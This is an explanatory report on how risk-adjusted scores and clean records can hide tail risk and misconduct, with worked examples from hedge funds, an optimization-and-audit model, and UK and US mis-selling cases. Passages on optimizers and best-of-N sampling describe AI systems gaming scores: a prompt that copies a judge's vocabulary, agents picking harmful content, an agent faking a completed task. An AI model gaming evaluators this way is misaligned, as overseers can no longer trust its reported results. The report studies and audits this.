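Lo built a hypothetical hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners, to show how good a record of this kind can look. The fund began with $10 million and each month sold put options on the S&P 500 that expired within three months. These options would pay their buyers if the index fell more than about 7% below its level at the time of sale. Lo applied this strategy to actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999.

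| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Monthly standard deviation | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

The strategy requires no forecasting ability, and Lo thinks few investors would pay hedge fund fees for it if they knew what it was. For comparison, in the running example, a record of misconduct with no fines has an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.7, and the honest strategy's is about 0.87.

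The fund lost 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, when Russia's default on its government debt upset markets around the world. It then gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months and finished the year up 87.3%. Lo says that strategies like this tend to have a low estimated standard deviation, but this fund's was well above the index's. Its high Sharpe ratio came from a very high average return over eight years in which share prices mostly rose. A reader who took 1998 for the worst case would still have underestimated the possible loss, because those eight years included no crash like the one in October 1987.

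Real funds may have taken similar risks without anyone intending to deceive. Jurek and Stafford (2013), in *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments*, found that simple strategies of selling index put options closely match the risks and pre-fee returns of broad hedge fund indices. Lo does not condemn the practice. Catastrophe reinsurers also sell protection against rare disasters, but they know the probabilities and hold capital against the losses. An evaluator who treats an unfined record as safe takes a comparable risk without knowing the probabilities or holding capital.

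### Simulated market manipulators

A recent simulation suggests that volatility measured in calm periods can also be misleading when software does the trading. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three types of reinforcement learning agent on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. Each agent could be out of the market, half invested or fully invested. The basic reward was risk-adjusted. It divided the return, after trading costs, by recent volatility and then subtracted a penalty for being invested during a crash.

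The "manipulator" also received a bonus for turnover and gave little weight to later rewards. These settings stood in for front-running (trading ahead of other people's orders) and wash trading (trading with oneself to create false volume). The "rational arbitrageur" faced extra penalties for volatility and turnover, and a third agent earned a bonus for following recent price trends.

The manipulators had lower baseline volatility than the active rational agents, but it spiked sharply during market stress. They had the fewest episodes of stress, though theirs lasted longest. An evaluator who measured them only in calm hours would have considered them the safer traders. Over a longer period they looked worse, because their Sharpe ratios jumped in good conditions and then deteriorated sharply, while the active rational agents had the most stable ratios.

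The evidence is weak. Aldridge and colleagues say their findings are based on one training run per configuration and on visual inspection of charts. Two of the rational agents stopped investing. The manipulators could not affect prices, had no victims and faced no fines, so their volatility spikes came from the market, not from punishment. A bonus for frequent trading produced returns that were riskier than their volatility in calm periods indicated, but the experiment cannot show that real manipulation would do the same.

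### How an unskilled manager copies a good record

Foster and Young (2007) proved in *The Hedge Fund Game* that the difficulty of judging managers by their returns is general. Their argument starts from a bet at fair odds. Suppose a fund has $100 million and a manager with no investment skill.

The manager sells contracts that each pay the buyer $1 million if some event with a 10% probability happens during the year. A fair price is $100,000 each. With the proceeds added, the fund can cover about 111 contracts, and the manager puts all the money in government bills that yield 4%. If the event does not happen, the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. If it does happen, the fund pays out $111 million and has about $4.5 million left. The average return is still 4%, because the bet was fair.

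The manager charges the customary fees of 2% of assets and 20% of returns above the 4% benchmark. The chance of getting through five years without a collapse is 59%, and expected fees over those years exceed $19 million.

The method works for any target. To multiply the benchmark return by a factor X, the manager sells bets that will ruin the fund with probability 1 − 1/X. If w is the money in the fund and c is the number of $1 bets sold, the fund must hold enough to cover all of them:

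c = w + c(1 − 1/X), so c = Xw

With probability 1/X nobody collects and the fund keeps Xw; otherwise it has nothing. On average it ends up with w, the amount it started with. By repeating this every year, the fund can copy a whole series of returns, and its chance of surviving to the end is 1 divided by the product of the yearly factors.

An unskilled manager can copy an extra return of 3% a year for ten years with a probability of 74%, or 10% a year for five years with a probability of 62%. In the running example, misconduct brings in an extra 0.5% a month, which an unskilled manager could match for three years with a probability of 84%. A three-year record could therefore belong to a skilled manager, a gambler who has not yet lost, or someone whose misconduct has not yet led to a fine, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the returns alone.

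The result requires a market where managers can sell such bets at or near a fair price, and it applies to managers who can tolerate ruin. It also describes the most deceptive kind of fund. Foster and Young doubt that real managers use such a transparent strategy, but they think some probably use more sophisticated versions.

In Bernhardt and Nosal's model in *Gambling for Dollars* (2013), investors keep money in a fund only if its return meets a cutoff. Weaker managers choose strategies that make them as likely as possible to meet the cutoff but lead to disaster if they miss, and over the years these disasters drive many of them out. Fines would also drive out dishonest managers, but slowly. If each were fined once in twenty years on average, half would still have clean records after almost 14 years.

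### Deferred bonuses, clawbacks and penalties

Foster and Young examined several changes to the manager's pay as possible remedies, including paying nothing until the end. Suppose a manager receives 20% of the fund's total excess return after ten years, during which the benchmark doubles. A manager who fakes an extra 3% a year has a 74% chance of collecting almost 14% of the fund's original value and a 26% chance of collecting nothing. Setting up the scheme costs next to nothing, so even a cautious manager would typically fake some amount.

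Making managers invest in their own funds does little better. A fair bet leaves the average value of the manager's own stake unchanged, so the expected fees from other people's money are a net gain. The manager may also be able to cancel the exposure by placing the opposite bet privately.

A clawback lets the firm take back a bonus it has already paid. For a bet that may ruin the fund, a full ten-year clawback leaves the manager with much the same prospects as a ten-year deferral, because under either one the manager loses the bonus only if the fund collapses within those ten years. Foster and Young (2010) conclude in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, the published version of their argument, that neither remedy will end the gaming unless managers also disclose their positions and strategies.

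In the running example, suppose a bonus is proportional to recorded return, so that misconduct doubles it, and a fine at any point in the deferral period cancels the whole bonus. A risk-neutral manager then prefers honesty only if the chance of keeping the larger bonus is below 50%. With one fine every twenty years, that chance is still 70% after a seven-year deferral and takes almost 14 years to fall to 50%.

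Outright penalties come closest to working in theory. To make sure the manager can pay, investors could demand a deposit, say $10 million for ten years, which the manager forfeits if the fund collapses. An unskilled manager who fakes an extra 3% a year has a 26% chance of losing the deposit and will take the job only if the success fees exceed about $3.4 million. But a skilled manager who can really earn an extra 3% a year gives up about $3.4 million by leaving the deposit in a safe asset, so they demand the same fees. Any penalty large enough to keep out unskilled, risk-neutral managers also keeps out the skilled ones whose records they copy.

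This last result does not carry over neatly to misconduct, because it depends on a skilled manager having a better use for the deposit. An honest salesperson who would have earned only the market return on that money loses nothing by depositing it, as long as the firm rarely punishes innocent people, while a dishonest one stands to lose it. Penalties can therefore separate honest from dishonest staff where they could not separate skilled from unskilled managers, up to the limit of what the staff can pay. Misconduct is harder to deter in another respect, because the gambler's bet only breaks even, while misconduct in the running example earns twice its expected fine.

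Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, are more optimistic about using pay to discourage gambling. They study managers who have some skill but may prefer hidden tail risk because it temporarily makes them look better. Contracts can deter this by moving the payment dates in response to cumulative performance. The aim is to stop capable managers from gambling, which is easier than screening out managers who have no ability.

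### What openness about positions adds

An investor who cannot identify the gambler from returns can ask to see the fund's positions. These would expose Capital Decimation Partners at once, because its account consists of put options it has sold. Foster and Young think any reform of pay must come with disclosure.

Disclosure works only if the investor can interpret it. Lo described a second hypothetical fund that sells no options but buys and sells ordinary shares to reproduce the same risk. In one stock, the fund held 5,850 shares when the price was $40.25 and 33,013 a week later, after the price had fallen to $36.50. It sold again as the price recovered. These trades copied the sale of a put option, but a casual reader would see only a manager who likes to buy at low prices. A real fund would hold several hundred such positions. *Systemic Risk and Hedge Funds* (Chan, Getmansky and colleagues,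 2007) repeats the example and its lesson that fully disclosing positions does not amount to disclosing risk.

Better statistics are a partial substitute. Foster, Stine and Young (2011), in *A Markov Test for Alpha*, propose a test for skill that makes no assumption about the shape of returns, so a manager cannot defeat it by hiding losses in the tail. If a manager has no skill, the compounded excess return is 1 on average, so by Markov's inequality the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. To pass the simplest version of such a test at the 5% level, a manager would have to multiply the benchmark result by 20, which takes 50 years at an extra 0.5% a month. Foster and colleagues report that their own test keeps substantial statistical power.

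However, a test for skill is poorly suited to finding misconduct. A long enough record would show that the gambler's extra return isn't real, but the misconduct strategy in the running example earns more than the honest one even after fines, 0.75% a month against 0.5%, so with enough data it should pass.

For misconduct, the equivalent of disclosing positions is examining the conduct itself. A bank could review a random sample of insurance sales and check whether each customer had any use for the policy. If one sale in twenty is unsuitable, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one, so the reviewer need not wait for a regulator to find it. The rule of three also applies here. If 300 randomly chosen sales are all suitable, the reviewer can rule out that more than about 1% of sales are unsuitable, provided the files are accurate and the reviewer can recognize an unsuitable sale.

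## Estimating how search raises the chance of choosing misconduct

Each comparison so far has been between one honest strategy and one dishonest one, but an optimizer may score thousands of strategies and keep only the best. Even if very few of them involve misconduct, there can be a good chance that one of those few scores highest. Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020) calculated that chance in *An unethical optimization principle*. Their principle holds that software maximizing risk-adjusted return will pick unethical strategies out of proportion to their number, unless its objective adequately accounts for the penalties.

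"Unethical" is used here in an economic sense, for any strategy that stakeholders might penalize through fines, compensation or boycotts once they understood it. Beale and colleagues give the example of a 2018 newspaper report that several motor insurers quoted appreciably higher premiums to a fictitious "Mohammed Smith" than to a "John Smith" with identical details. A strategy in this case is a rule that turns a customer's details into a quote. Software that tests a huge number of these rules for profitability may settle on one that discriminates by name, although nobody instructed it to.

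### How a missing penalty changes the ranking

The model splits the true result of a strategy into three parts:

T = A − C + Q

A is the apparent risk-adjusted return, which the optimizer maximizes. T is the true risk-adjusted return. C is the risk-adjusted cost of the penalty, which is positive for unethical strategies and zero for ethical ones. The optimizer has no information about C. Q covers every other error in the prediction.

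Rearranging the score gives A = (T − Q) + C. Beale and colleagues assume that T − Q has the same distribution for ethical and unethical strategies, so an unethical strategy scores higher on average by the expected value of C, the missing penalty.

Penalties also differ from one unethical strategy to another, which spreads the strategies' scores more widely. If C is uncorrelated with T − Q, their variances add, so a penalty whose standard deviation is two thirds that of T − Q makes the standard deviation of the scores 20% larger. At that ratio, the extra spread would disappear only if the correlation between C and T − Q were −1/3 or lower.

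Two numbers, Δ and γ, summarize the advantage. The average unethical score exceeds the average ethical score by Δ, and the standard deviation of unethical scores is 1 + γ times that of ethical scores. γ describes how much scores differ between strategies, not the month-to-month variance of a single strategy, which λ penalizes.

Since T already includes penalties, the assumption about T − Q means that both kinds of strategy do equally well after penalties. This is a strong assumption, and the running example violates it. At λ = 5, misconduct scores −0.2% a month after the fine is counted, while honesty scores 0.3%. The result holds under a weaker assumption, because the optimizer uses only A and so responds to the extra 0.5% that misconduct earns before any fine. If both kinds of strategy earned the same before penalties, with the same spread, they would have similar scores and search would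 pick misconduct no more often than chance.

### The unethical odds ratio

Let η be the share of available strategies that are unethical, and let pU be the probability that the one with the highest score is unethical. The unethical odds ratio, Υ (capital upsilon), compares the odds:

Υ = [pU / (1 − pU)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)]

If 5% of strategies are unethical and Υ is 10, the odds of choosing an unethical one rise from 1:19 to 10:19, which makes the probability, pU, about 0.35. If only 1% are unethical, the same Υ gives a pU of about 0.09. Υ compares the optimizer with what Heather Battey, quoted in Dunning's *New mathematical principle used to prevent AI from making unethical decisions*, called "a less sophisticated system that would pick a strategy arbitrarily". A human manager might do better or worse than an arbitrary pick, so a high Υ does not prove that replacing the manager with software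 increases misconduct.

Suppose an investor in the running example picks the fund with the highest average return over three years from a group of 100. Ninety-five funds follow the honest strategy and five follow the misconduct strategy, and no regulator has fined any of them yet. If the funds' luck is independent, the honest funds' averages vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.33% a month, so the extra 0.5% from misconduct equals 1.5 standard deviations. The top fund is then one of the five misconduct funds 58% of the time, and Υ is about 27. A variance penalty would barely change this, since none of the records contains a fine.

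### How far the odds rise in a large search

Beale and colleagues suppose that the optimizer draws S strategies at random, and they compare the best ethical score with the best unethical one. Which is higher depends on the upper tail of the scores, meaning how quickly very high scores become rare.

If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of n scores lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. With γ at 0.2, the best unethical score grows 1.2 times as fast as the best ethical one, so the gap widens as the search grows. A higher average with no extra spread is also enough to make an unethical choice almost certain in a very large search, because the best score varies less by chance as n grows. Any positive Δ or γ therefore drives pU to one and Υ to infinity as the search grows, however small η is. Beale and colleagues doubt that η would shrink towards zero in a larger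 search, since someone could presumably tweak any ethical strategy to make it more profitable but unethical.

With exponential tails, which are a little fatter, extra spread still drives Υ to infinity, but a higher average alone raises Υ only to a limit of e^Δ, where Δ is measured in standard deviations. For Δ = 0.5, the limit is about 1.65.

With Pareto tails, very high scores are much more common, and the chance of a score above x falls only as x^−ν. For an unethical strategy the chance is close to [x / (1 + γ)]^−ν when x is large, which is (1 + γ)^ν times as high. This gives the limit

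Υ → (1 + γ)^ν

Δ drops out because a fixed advantage is negligible next to such large scores. The same limit holds for Student t distributions with ν degrees of freedom. For ν = 7, Υ tends to about 1.4 if γ is 0.05 and about 17 if γ is 0.5. A lower ν means a fatter tail and a smaller Υ, because the winning score then depends more on luck.

Fat tails soften the effect only if both groups share them. Beale and colleagues' appendix shows that if unethical scores have the fatter tail, unethical strategies win with probability one in a large enough search. Unethical scores could have the fatter tail if the missing penalties were occasionally enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a general version of this problem, where a measure equals the true goal plus an error. When the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, pushing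 the measure too high harms the goal. By the paper's rough rule, even a measure with a 0.99 correlation with the goal is unsafe for selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assumed that the error is independent of the goal. This is doubtful for misconduct, because the most harmful strategies may have the largest missing penalties. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption. In one of its examples, large errors occur with low values of the goal, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. This happens faster when the error's tail is lighter, so an auditor can't judge the danger from the thickness of the tail alone.

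### Results for searches of realistic size

Real searches are finite, and Beale and colleagues simulated a search over 10,000 strategies, 10% of them unethical. The table shows the percentage of simulations in which the best strategy was unethical. For normal scores, Δ is measured in standard deviations.

| Advantage of unethical strategies | Normal scores | Student t, ν = 12 | Student t, ν = 4 |
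|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 9.8% | 9.7% |
| Higher average (Δ = 0.5) | 41.4% | 20.4% | 11.8% |
| Wider spread (γ = 0.2) | 54.0% | 33.7% | 17.9% |
| Both | 86.8% | 50.1% | 20.7% |

For ν = 4 and γ = 0.2, the formula above gives a limiting probability of about 19%, but the appendix gives about 15%.

The size of the search matters most when tails are thin. With normal scores and both advantages, the best strategy is unethical 23% of the time in a search of ten strategies, 43% in one of 100, and 87% in the simulated search of 10,000. Beale and colleagues describe Υ as growing roughly in line with log S for normal returns, but here going from 100 to 10,000 strategies doubles log S and multiplies Υ by about nine, from 7 to 59.

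These figures assume independent scores, but similar strategies tend to earn similar returns. The appendix suggests measuring this dependence with χ, the chance that one strategy's score is extremely high given that another's is. A pair of strategies then counts as about 2 − χ independent ones. To test the idea, Beale and colleagues joined 1,001 independent normal values with straight lines and sampled the resulting curve at about 10,000 points. High values were nearly independent once the points were one or two of the original steps apart, so the 10,000 points counted as roughly 500 to 1,000 independent strategies.

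Overlap therefore slows the rise in pU without stopping it. It can also change the effective share of misconduct. If 1,000 unethical strategies are all small variants of one trick, they provide only a few independent chances at a lucky draw, while a more varied set of ethical strategies provides many. An auditor should estimate the number of independent strategies separately for each group.

### Searches that are not random

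Best-of-N sampling is the closest match to the model's random search. A language model writes N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analysed it in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* as the same kind of competition, but between correct and incorrect answers instead of ethical and unethical strategies. They scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often had larger variance, so an incorrect answer can score highest when N is large enough.

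The danger is not universal. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested public data with 32 answers to each question and found that accuracy rarely declined, and only in code generation. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that larger N increasingly favours candidates with overestimated scores. All three studies concern errors in scoring, so they support the mathematics of the race but do not estimate how often real optimizers choose misconduct.

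Other optimizers do not sample at random. Training, for example, changes a model's weights step by step, and each step builds on the last. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares best-of-N sampling with training and automated prompt revision, and finds no fixed order of vulnerability. Training can make a behaviour common that random sampling would almost never find, but it can also move towards behaviour that the score measures accurately. In one case from the paper, a revised prompt raised the share of a system's explanations that passed an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Υ calculated for random search is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for a trained system.

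### When the score includes part of the penalty

The principle depends on the score omitting the penalty, and it would hold equally for an optimizer that maximized plain average return. Recording part of the penalty may be enough to remove the effect. Among the 100 funds above, deducting 0.5% a month from each dishonest fund would cancel its advantage and bring the chance of picking one back to 5%. The full charge for the fine at λ = 5 is 1.00% a month, so the evaluator would need to record only half of it.

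A charge that is sufficient on average can still fail in a large search if it is too high for some unethical strategies and too low for others. The unethical group then has a lower average score but a wider spread. For normal scores, Yano and colleagues give a rough size at which the group with the wider spread catches up:

n* = exp[Δ² / (2γ²)]

With Δ at −0.5 and γ at 0.2, n* is only 23, but this version of the formula does not account for the relative size of the groups. If one strategy in ten is unethical, the crossover rises to around a million strategies. A charge of this kind could therefore pass every test on a few thousand strategies and still fail in use.

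### Cases outside the principle

If the score includes the full penalty at its true probability, the deterrence inequality applies instead. The ranking also doesn't change if the score omits the same penalty from every strategy, because, as Wahi notes, a constant error does not affect which option comes first.

A harmful strategy that nobody will ever penalize counts as ethical under Beale and colleagues' definition, because its C is zero. Such strategies include exploiting profitable loopholes that break no rule, which language models can also find. An auditor can instead classify strategies by the harm they do. The formulas for Υ still apply, because they use only the gap in scores between the two groups.

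Agents sometimes choose misconduct that does not raise their score. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), language-model agents competed in a simulated market for memes, and under economic pressure they chose harmful content that did not earn higher returns. They chose it from the first round, before they could have learned which content earned more. Competition between options on score cannot explain that choice, so an audit of the scores alone would not have predicted it.

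The effect can reverse. If scores are normally distributed and misconduct makes them more uniform, so that γ is negative, a large enough search favours ethical strategies even when they score lower on average. An auditor should therefore estimate γ rather than assume it is positive.

### Auditing the top-ranked strategies

Because search concentrates misconduct near the top of the ranking, an auditor can look for it there. Beale and colleagues' method has four steps:

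1. Draw a large random sample of the strategies open to the optimizer, and score each one.
2. Rank them by score and take the top k, where k is a small part of the sample.
3. Inspect those k strategies by hand, and let p̂ be the share that are unethical.
4. Estimate the share of unethical strategies in the whole space as η̂ = p̂ / [(1 − p̂)Υ + p̂].

The last step must use the Υ for the top k strategies, which is the proportion of unethical strategies that score above the cut-off divided by the proportion of ethical ones that do. In the simulation with normal scores and both advantages, 38.6% of the top 200 strategies were unethical and this Υ was about 5.7, which gives an η̂ of 10%, matching the true share. Mistakenly using the Υ for the single best strategy, 59, gives an η̂ of 1%.

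Calculating that value requires estimates of Δ and γ, which means inspecting some strategies further down the ranking. An auditor able to do this may prefer to estimate η directly from a random sample. In the simulated case, a random sample of 200 strategies would contain about 20 unethical ones and estimate η to within about four percentage points. Beale and colleagues warn against relying heavily on the precision of their estimates.

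The inspection in step 3 is more useful than the estimate in step 4. The top 200 contained about 77 unethical strategies, nearly four times as many as a random sample of the same size, and these were the ones the optimizer was most likely to choose. Examining them can show which kinds of misconduct the score rewards. Their share of the top 200 should not be used as an estimate of pU, because it is far below the actual value of 86.8% in this case. Fitting a curve to the tails of the two groups gave a much closer average estimate of 90.3%, but individual estimates varied widely.

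Fat tails make the audit less informative. A statistical test on the top 200 detected a difference between ethical and unethical scores in 90% of simulations with normal scores, 33% with ν = 12, and 5% with ν = 4, which is no better than the test's false alarm rate.

Regulators have used similar methods on people. The UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) criticized firms for relying on routine monitoring when they could have checked staff with high sales volumes more. By the time the FSA published *Risks to customers from financial incentives* (2013), some firms had introduced extra monitoring of their higher performers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2011) screened hedge funds for returns that looked inconsistent with their strategies or with other benchmarks, then investigated the outliers. In December 2011, it announced actions against three firms and six individuals.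 One firm, ThinkStrategy, had allegedly given investors the false impression that its returns were consistently positive with minimal volatility. A later case, against Yorkville Advisors, was the seventh to come from the screening. The SEC did not announce how many of the funds it flagged turned out to be honest, so its cases do not show how accurate the method is.

People who know about a top-k audit can keep their scores just below the cut-off, so an auditor should also inspect some randomly chosen strategies. The sample must also be large enough for the search it is meant to check. Gui and colleagues show that the outcome of a search over N candidates depends mainly on the top 1/N of the score distribution, and that no finite pool can rule out failure in a larger search. An audit of 10,000 strategies could miss a problem that appears when the optimizer searches ten million.

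## Learning from mis-selling cases in finance

Banks have paid large sums for misconduct in ordinary retail products, usually long after they earned the revenue. Boston Consulting Group put the fines that banks worldwide paid between the financial crisis and the end of 2016 at $321 billion. Payment protection insurance, Wells Fargo's unauthorized accounts and UK motor finance commissions show that such costs can take many years to appear in the sellers' financial results.

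### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covered a borrower's loan or card repayments for a time after redundancy, accident or illness. British firms began selling it in the 1970s and sold most policies between 1990 and 2010, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which replaced the FSA in 2013. Many buyers did not need it.

Income from PPI was large and steady. Daley, personal finance editor of *The Independent*, put premiums at £4.4 billion. Insurers paid 14% of that back in claims, compared with 78% for motor insurance and 54% for home insurance. Lenders gained because they sold the cover together with the credit. The Competition Commission's *PPI — FINAL REPORT* (2009) concluded that they faced little or no competition at the point of sale. The Commission had provisionally estimated that customers were overpaying by more than £1.4 billion a year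 (Alcock, 2008, *Borrowers overcharged £1.4bn a year for loan insurance*).

Customers' complaints exposed the problem. Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with debt and consumer problems, made a "super-complaint" about the whole market in September 2005, and the Office of Fair Trading referred the market to the Competition Commission in 2007. The early fines were tiny. The two that Life Insurance International gives as notable examples together equal about three hours of premiums for the whole market. They were £610,000 for a General Electric subsidiary in 2007 and £1.085 million for HFC Bank, part of HSBC, in 2008.

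In January 2009 the Commission proposed banning lenders from selling PPI during a credit sale and for seven days afterwards. Barclays appealed, and a tribunal told the Commission to reconsider the inconvenience to customers. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the Commission confirmed the ban in October 2010, five years after the super-complaint.

The large costs came from compensation for past sales. The banks challenged the FSA's rules on handling PPI complaints and lost in the High Court in April 2011. They began to set money aside that year, in many cases for policies sold before 2000. By April 2021 firms had refunded more than £38.3 billion, according to the FCA's *PPI complaints*. Customers had made over 32.4 million complaints by the FCA's final report on the August 2019 deadline, and firms were paying redress in over 80% of cases where the customer had held a policy.

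The rule of three applies only to independent trials, so a bank that had sold a million policies without a penalty could not use it to conclude that at most three sales in a million would ever cost it money. Once the banks had lost in court, nearly every past sale was open to the same complaint. A million sales without a penalty had therefore provided little more evidence than one.

The number of complaints also depended on publicity. During the FCA's awareness campaign, customers made 3.7 million complaints in the first ten months and 8.9 million in the last fourteen. Many of these customers presumably would never have complained without the campaign. The consumer group Which? said nobody will ever know how many victims got nothing back.

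### Wells Fargo's unauthorized accounts

Between 2011 and 2015, branch staff at Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, may have opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards without customers' permission. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported these figures from the bank's own analysis in its September 2016 consent order. Most of the accounts never incurred a charge, and fees on the rest came to only about $2.4 million.

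Staff gained by meeting the sales targets their bonuses and jobs depended on. The bank could report a better "cross-sell" figure, the average number of products per household, which it promoted to investors as a measure of its success. An auditor who looked for misconduct in the bank's fee income would have found almost no sign of it.

Wells Fargo customers had little reason to notice an empty account opened without their consent. The *Los Angeles Times* described the sales pressure in December 2013, the Los Angeles city attorney sued in May 2015, and in September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to the city and two federal regulators. In 2020 it paid $3 billion to settle investigations by the Department of Justice and the SEC, and admitted misconduct going back to 2002. The Federal Reserve also capped the bank's total assets from 2018 to 2025, and the business it lost as a result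 is not included in any total of its fines.

The bank did punish some junior staff, dismissing about 5,300 employees over five years, or roughly 1% of its branch workforce a year. The threat of dismissal was evidently not enough to stop the misconduct, perhaps because staff could also lose their jobs for missing sales targets. If so, honest selling was the riskier choice, as honest work was for the agent that could fake a completed task, and a variance penalty on each banker's monthly sales could have made cheating more attractive.

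### UK motor finance commissions

When a British driver buys a car on credit, the dealer usually arranges the loan and the lender pays the dealer a commission. Under a discretionary commission arrangement, the dealer could also choose the interest rate, within limits. In one common form, the lender set a minimum rate, say 5%, and the dealer's commission grew with every point charged above it.

The FCA's *Diagnostic report* (2026) counts 12.0 million of these agreements that paid a commission, at lenders covering about 89% of the market. The average commission was £754. In a review of more than 3,300 customer files, 60% of customers had been told that the lender might or would pay a commission, but none had been told the amount or that the arrangement was discretionary.

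From 2007 to 2014, the average interest rate was 13.6% on discretionary agreements and 8.3% on the others. From 2014 to 2025, the averages were 10.5% and 9.1%. These gaps may overstate the effect of the commission, since discretionary loans were smaller on average and their borrowers may have been riskier. For agreements from April 2014, the FCA estimates the average loss at 17% of the interest rate, so a borrower who paid 10.5% would otherwise have paid about 8.7%. The lender collected that difference as a small part of millions of monthly payments.

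According to Global Relay's *Still fuel in the tank of the motor finance commission claims story*, the FCA announced a review of the motor finance market in April 2017 and banned discretionary commission in January 2021. The ban stopped new agreements with such commission but penalized no one for the old ones. According to a timeline by the accountants Grant Thornton, the Court of Appeal ruled in October 2024 that brokers needed the customer's informed consent to a commission, and the Supreme Court confirmed in August 2025 that one borrower, Marcus Johnson, had been in an unfair relationship with the lender. The Supreme Court rejected the wider grounds for the Court of Appeal's ruling.

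On 30 March 2026 the FCA set up a compensation scheme for agreements made between April 2007 and November 2024. It covers customers who were not told about a discretionary commission, a very high commission, or a contract that tied the dealer to one lender. About 12.1 million agreements qualify, and the average redress is £829. If everybody claimed, lenders would owe £10.0 billion. The FCA expects 75% to take part, which would leave £2.5 billion unpaid even if every lender complied. It also excluded about 1.5 million agreements with small commissions because it thought they probably influenced nobody.

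Three finance companies owned by carmakers or banks, and a consumer group, challenged the scheme, and parts of it have been suspended since July. The FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended* explains that lenders need not calculate or pay redress until the Upper Tribunal has finished with the case, which it will hear from 16 February to 3 March 2027. On 26 November 2026 the FCA admitted that it had put some agreements in the wrong category when it calculated the 17% figure. *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors* (Wraight, 2026) reported that the correction should change average compensation by less than £10 an agreement, and that the FCA had asked Barclays to pause its settlement offers to customers.

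If the tribunal overturns the scheme, the FCA may tell lenders to handle complaints one by one. A revised scheme could delay payment until 2028 or later, more than twenty years after the earliest agreements.

### Whether the penalties exceeded the gains

The three cases allow only rough comparisons of cost with income.

| | Income | Penalties | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI | £3.8bn a year in premiums, after claims | £38.3bn refunded by April 2021 | About ten years of income |
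| Wells Fargo | $2.4m in fees, 2011–15 | $3.2bn in the 2016 and 2020 settlements | More than 1,000 times the fees |
| Discretionary motor commission | £9.0bn in commission | £8.6bn owed, with interest, if everyone claims | 95% of the commission |

The PPI figure uses one year's premiums and leaves out the cost of selling the policies. Lenders sold PPI heavily for about twenty years, probably for less income in the early years, so the table does not show whether they lost money overall. The Wells Fargo settlements cover a longer period than the fees do, but even if the true fee total were ten times as high, the settlements would still be more than 100 times the fees. The bank's real gain was the effect of the false accounts on its reputation with investors, which is much harder to measure.

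In motor finance, dealers received the commission, but lenders must pay the redress. The dealer who chose the interest rate pays nothing under the scheme unless the lender can recover the money. The FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026) attributes 57% of the total cost to banks and 42% to lenders owned by carmakers. The 95% also falls to about 71% if only three quarters of customers take part.

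Refunds alone may fail to deter misconduct even if the firm is certain to be caught. Suppose a lender overcharges a customer by £100 and must refund it after 12 years with simple interest of 4% a year, a total of £148. If the lender has earned a compound 8% a year on the money, it now has £252. If only 75% of overcharged customers claim, the average refund is £111 per overcharged customer. If administrative costs are about 21% of redress, as the FCA expects for the motor scheme, the total rises to £135. The lender still keeps nearly half of the £252.

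The 8% is an assumption, but at 4% the lender would still profit, with £160 against a cost of £135. The motor scheme is somewhat harsher than this example because in most cases it averages the estimated loss with the commission, which is usually larger. A fine on top of the refund would also change the result. Without a fine, a risk-neutral lender has no reason to stop. A variance penalty adds little, because a cost that is certain to arrive has almost no variance.

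### How banks modelled misconduct losses

Banks must hold capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb unexpected losses. Basel II, an international agreement completed by regulators in 2006, extended this requirement to operational risk, the risk of loss from failures of people, processes or systems. Szendrey and colleagues explain that European guidelines treat conduct risk as part of operational risk. Under Basel II's advanced measurement approach, a bank could use its own model to calculate the capital it needed for operational risk, if its regulator gave permission.

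A typical model estimated how many losses the bank would have in a year and how large each would be. It then simulated many possible years, and the bank held enough capital to cover all but the worst year in a thousand. Basel II required at least five years of the bank's own loss data. In 2008, five years of data would have contained hardly any PPI refunds, although lenders had already sold most of the policies. The model could be statistically sound and still rate the product as nearly risk-free.

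After the 2007–09 financial crisis, losses from misconduct and other operational failures often exceeded the capital that the rules required for them. This was partly because of the missing data and partly because models reduced the total to allow for diversification. Suppose a bank needs £100 million of capital for each of ten product lines. If the losses are independent, a common shortcut is to take the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives £316 million. If one court ruling or one bad sales culture affects all ten lines, the bank may need the full £1 billion. Correlated fines had the same effect on the firm with 100 trading desks.

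More sophisticated models could have a similar flaw. Many linked the risks with a Gaussian copula, a formula in which losses can move together in ordinary years but the most extreme losses are almost independent. In 2015, the European Banking Authority ruled out using it to link operational risks.

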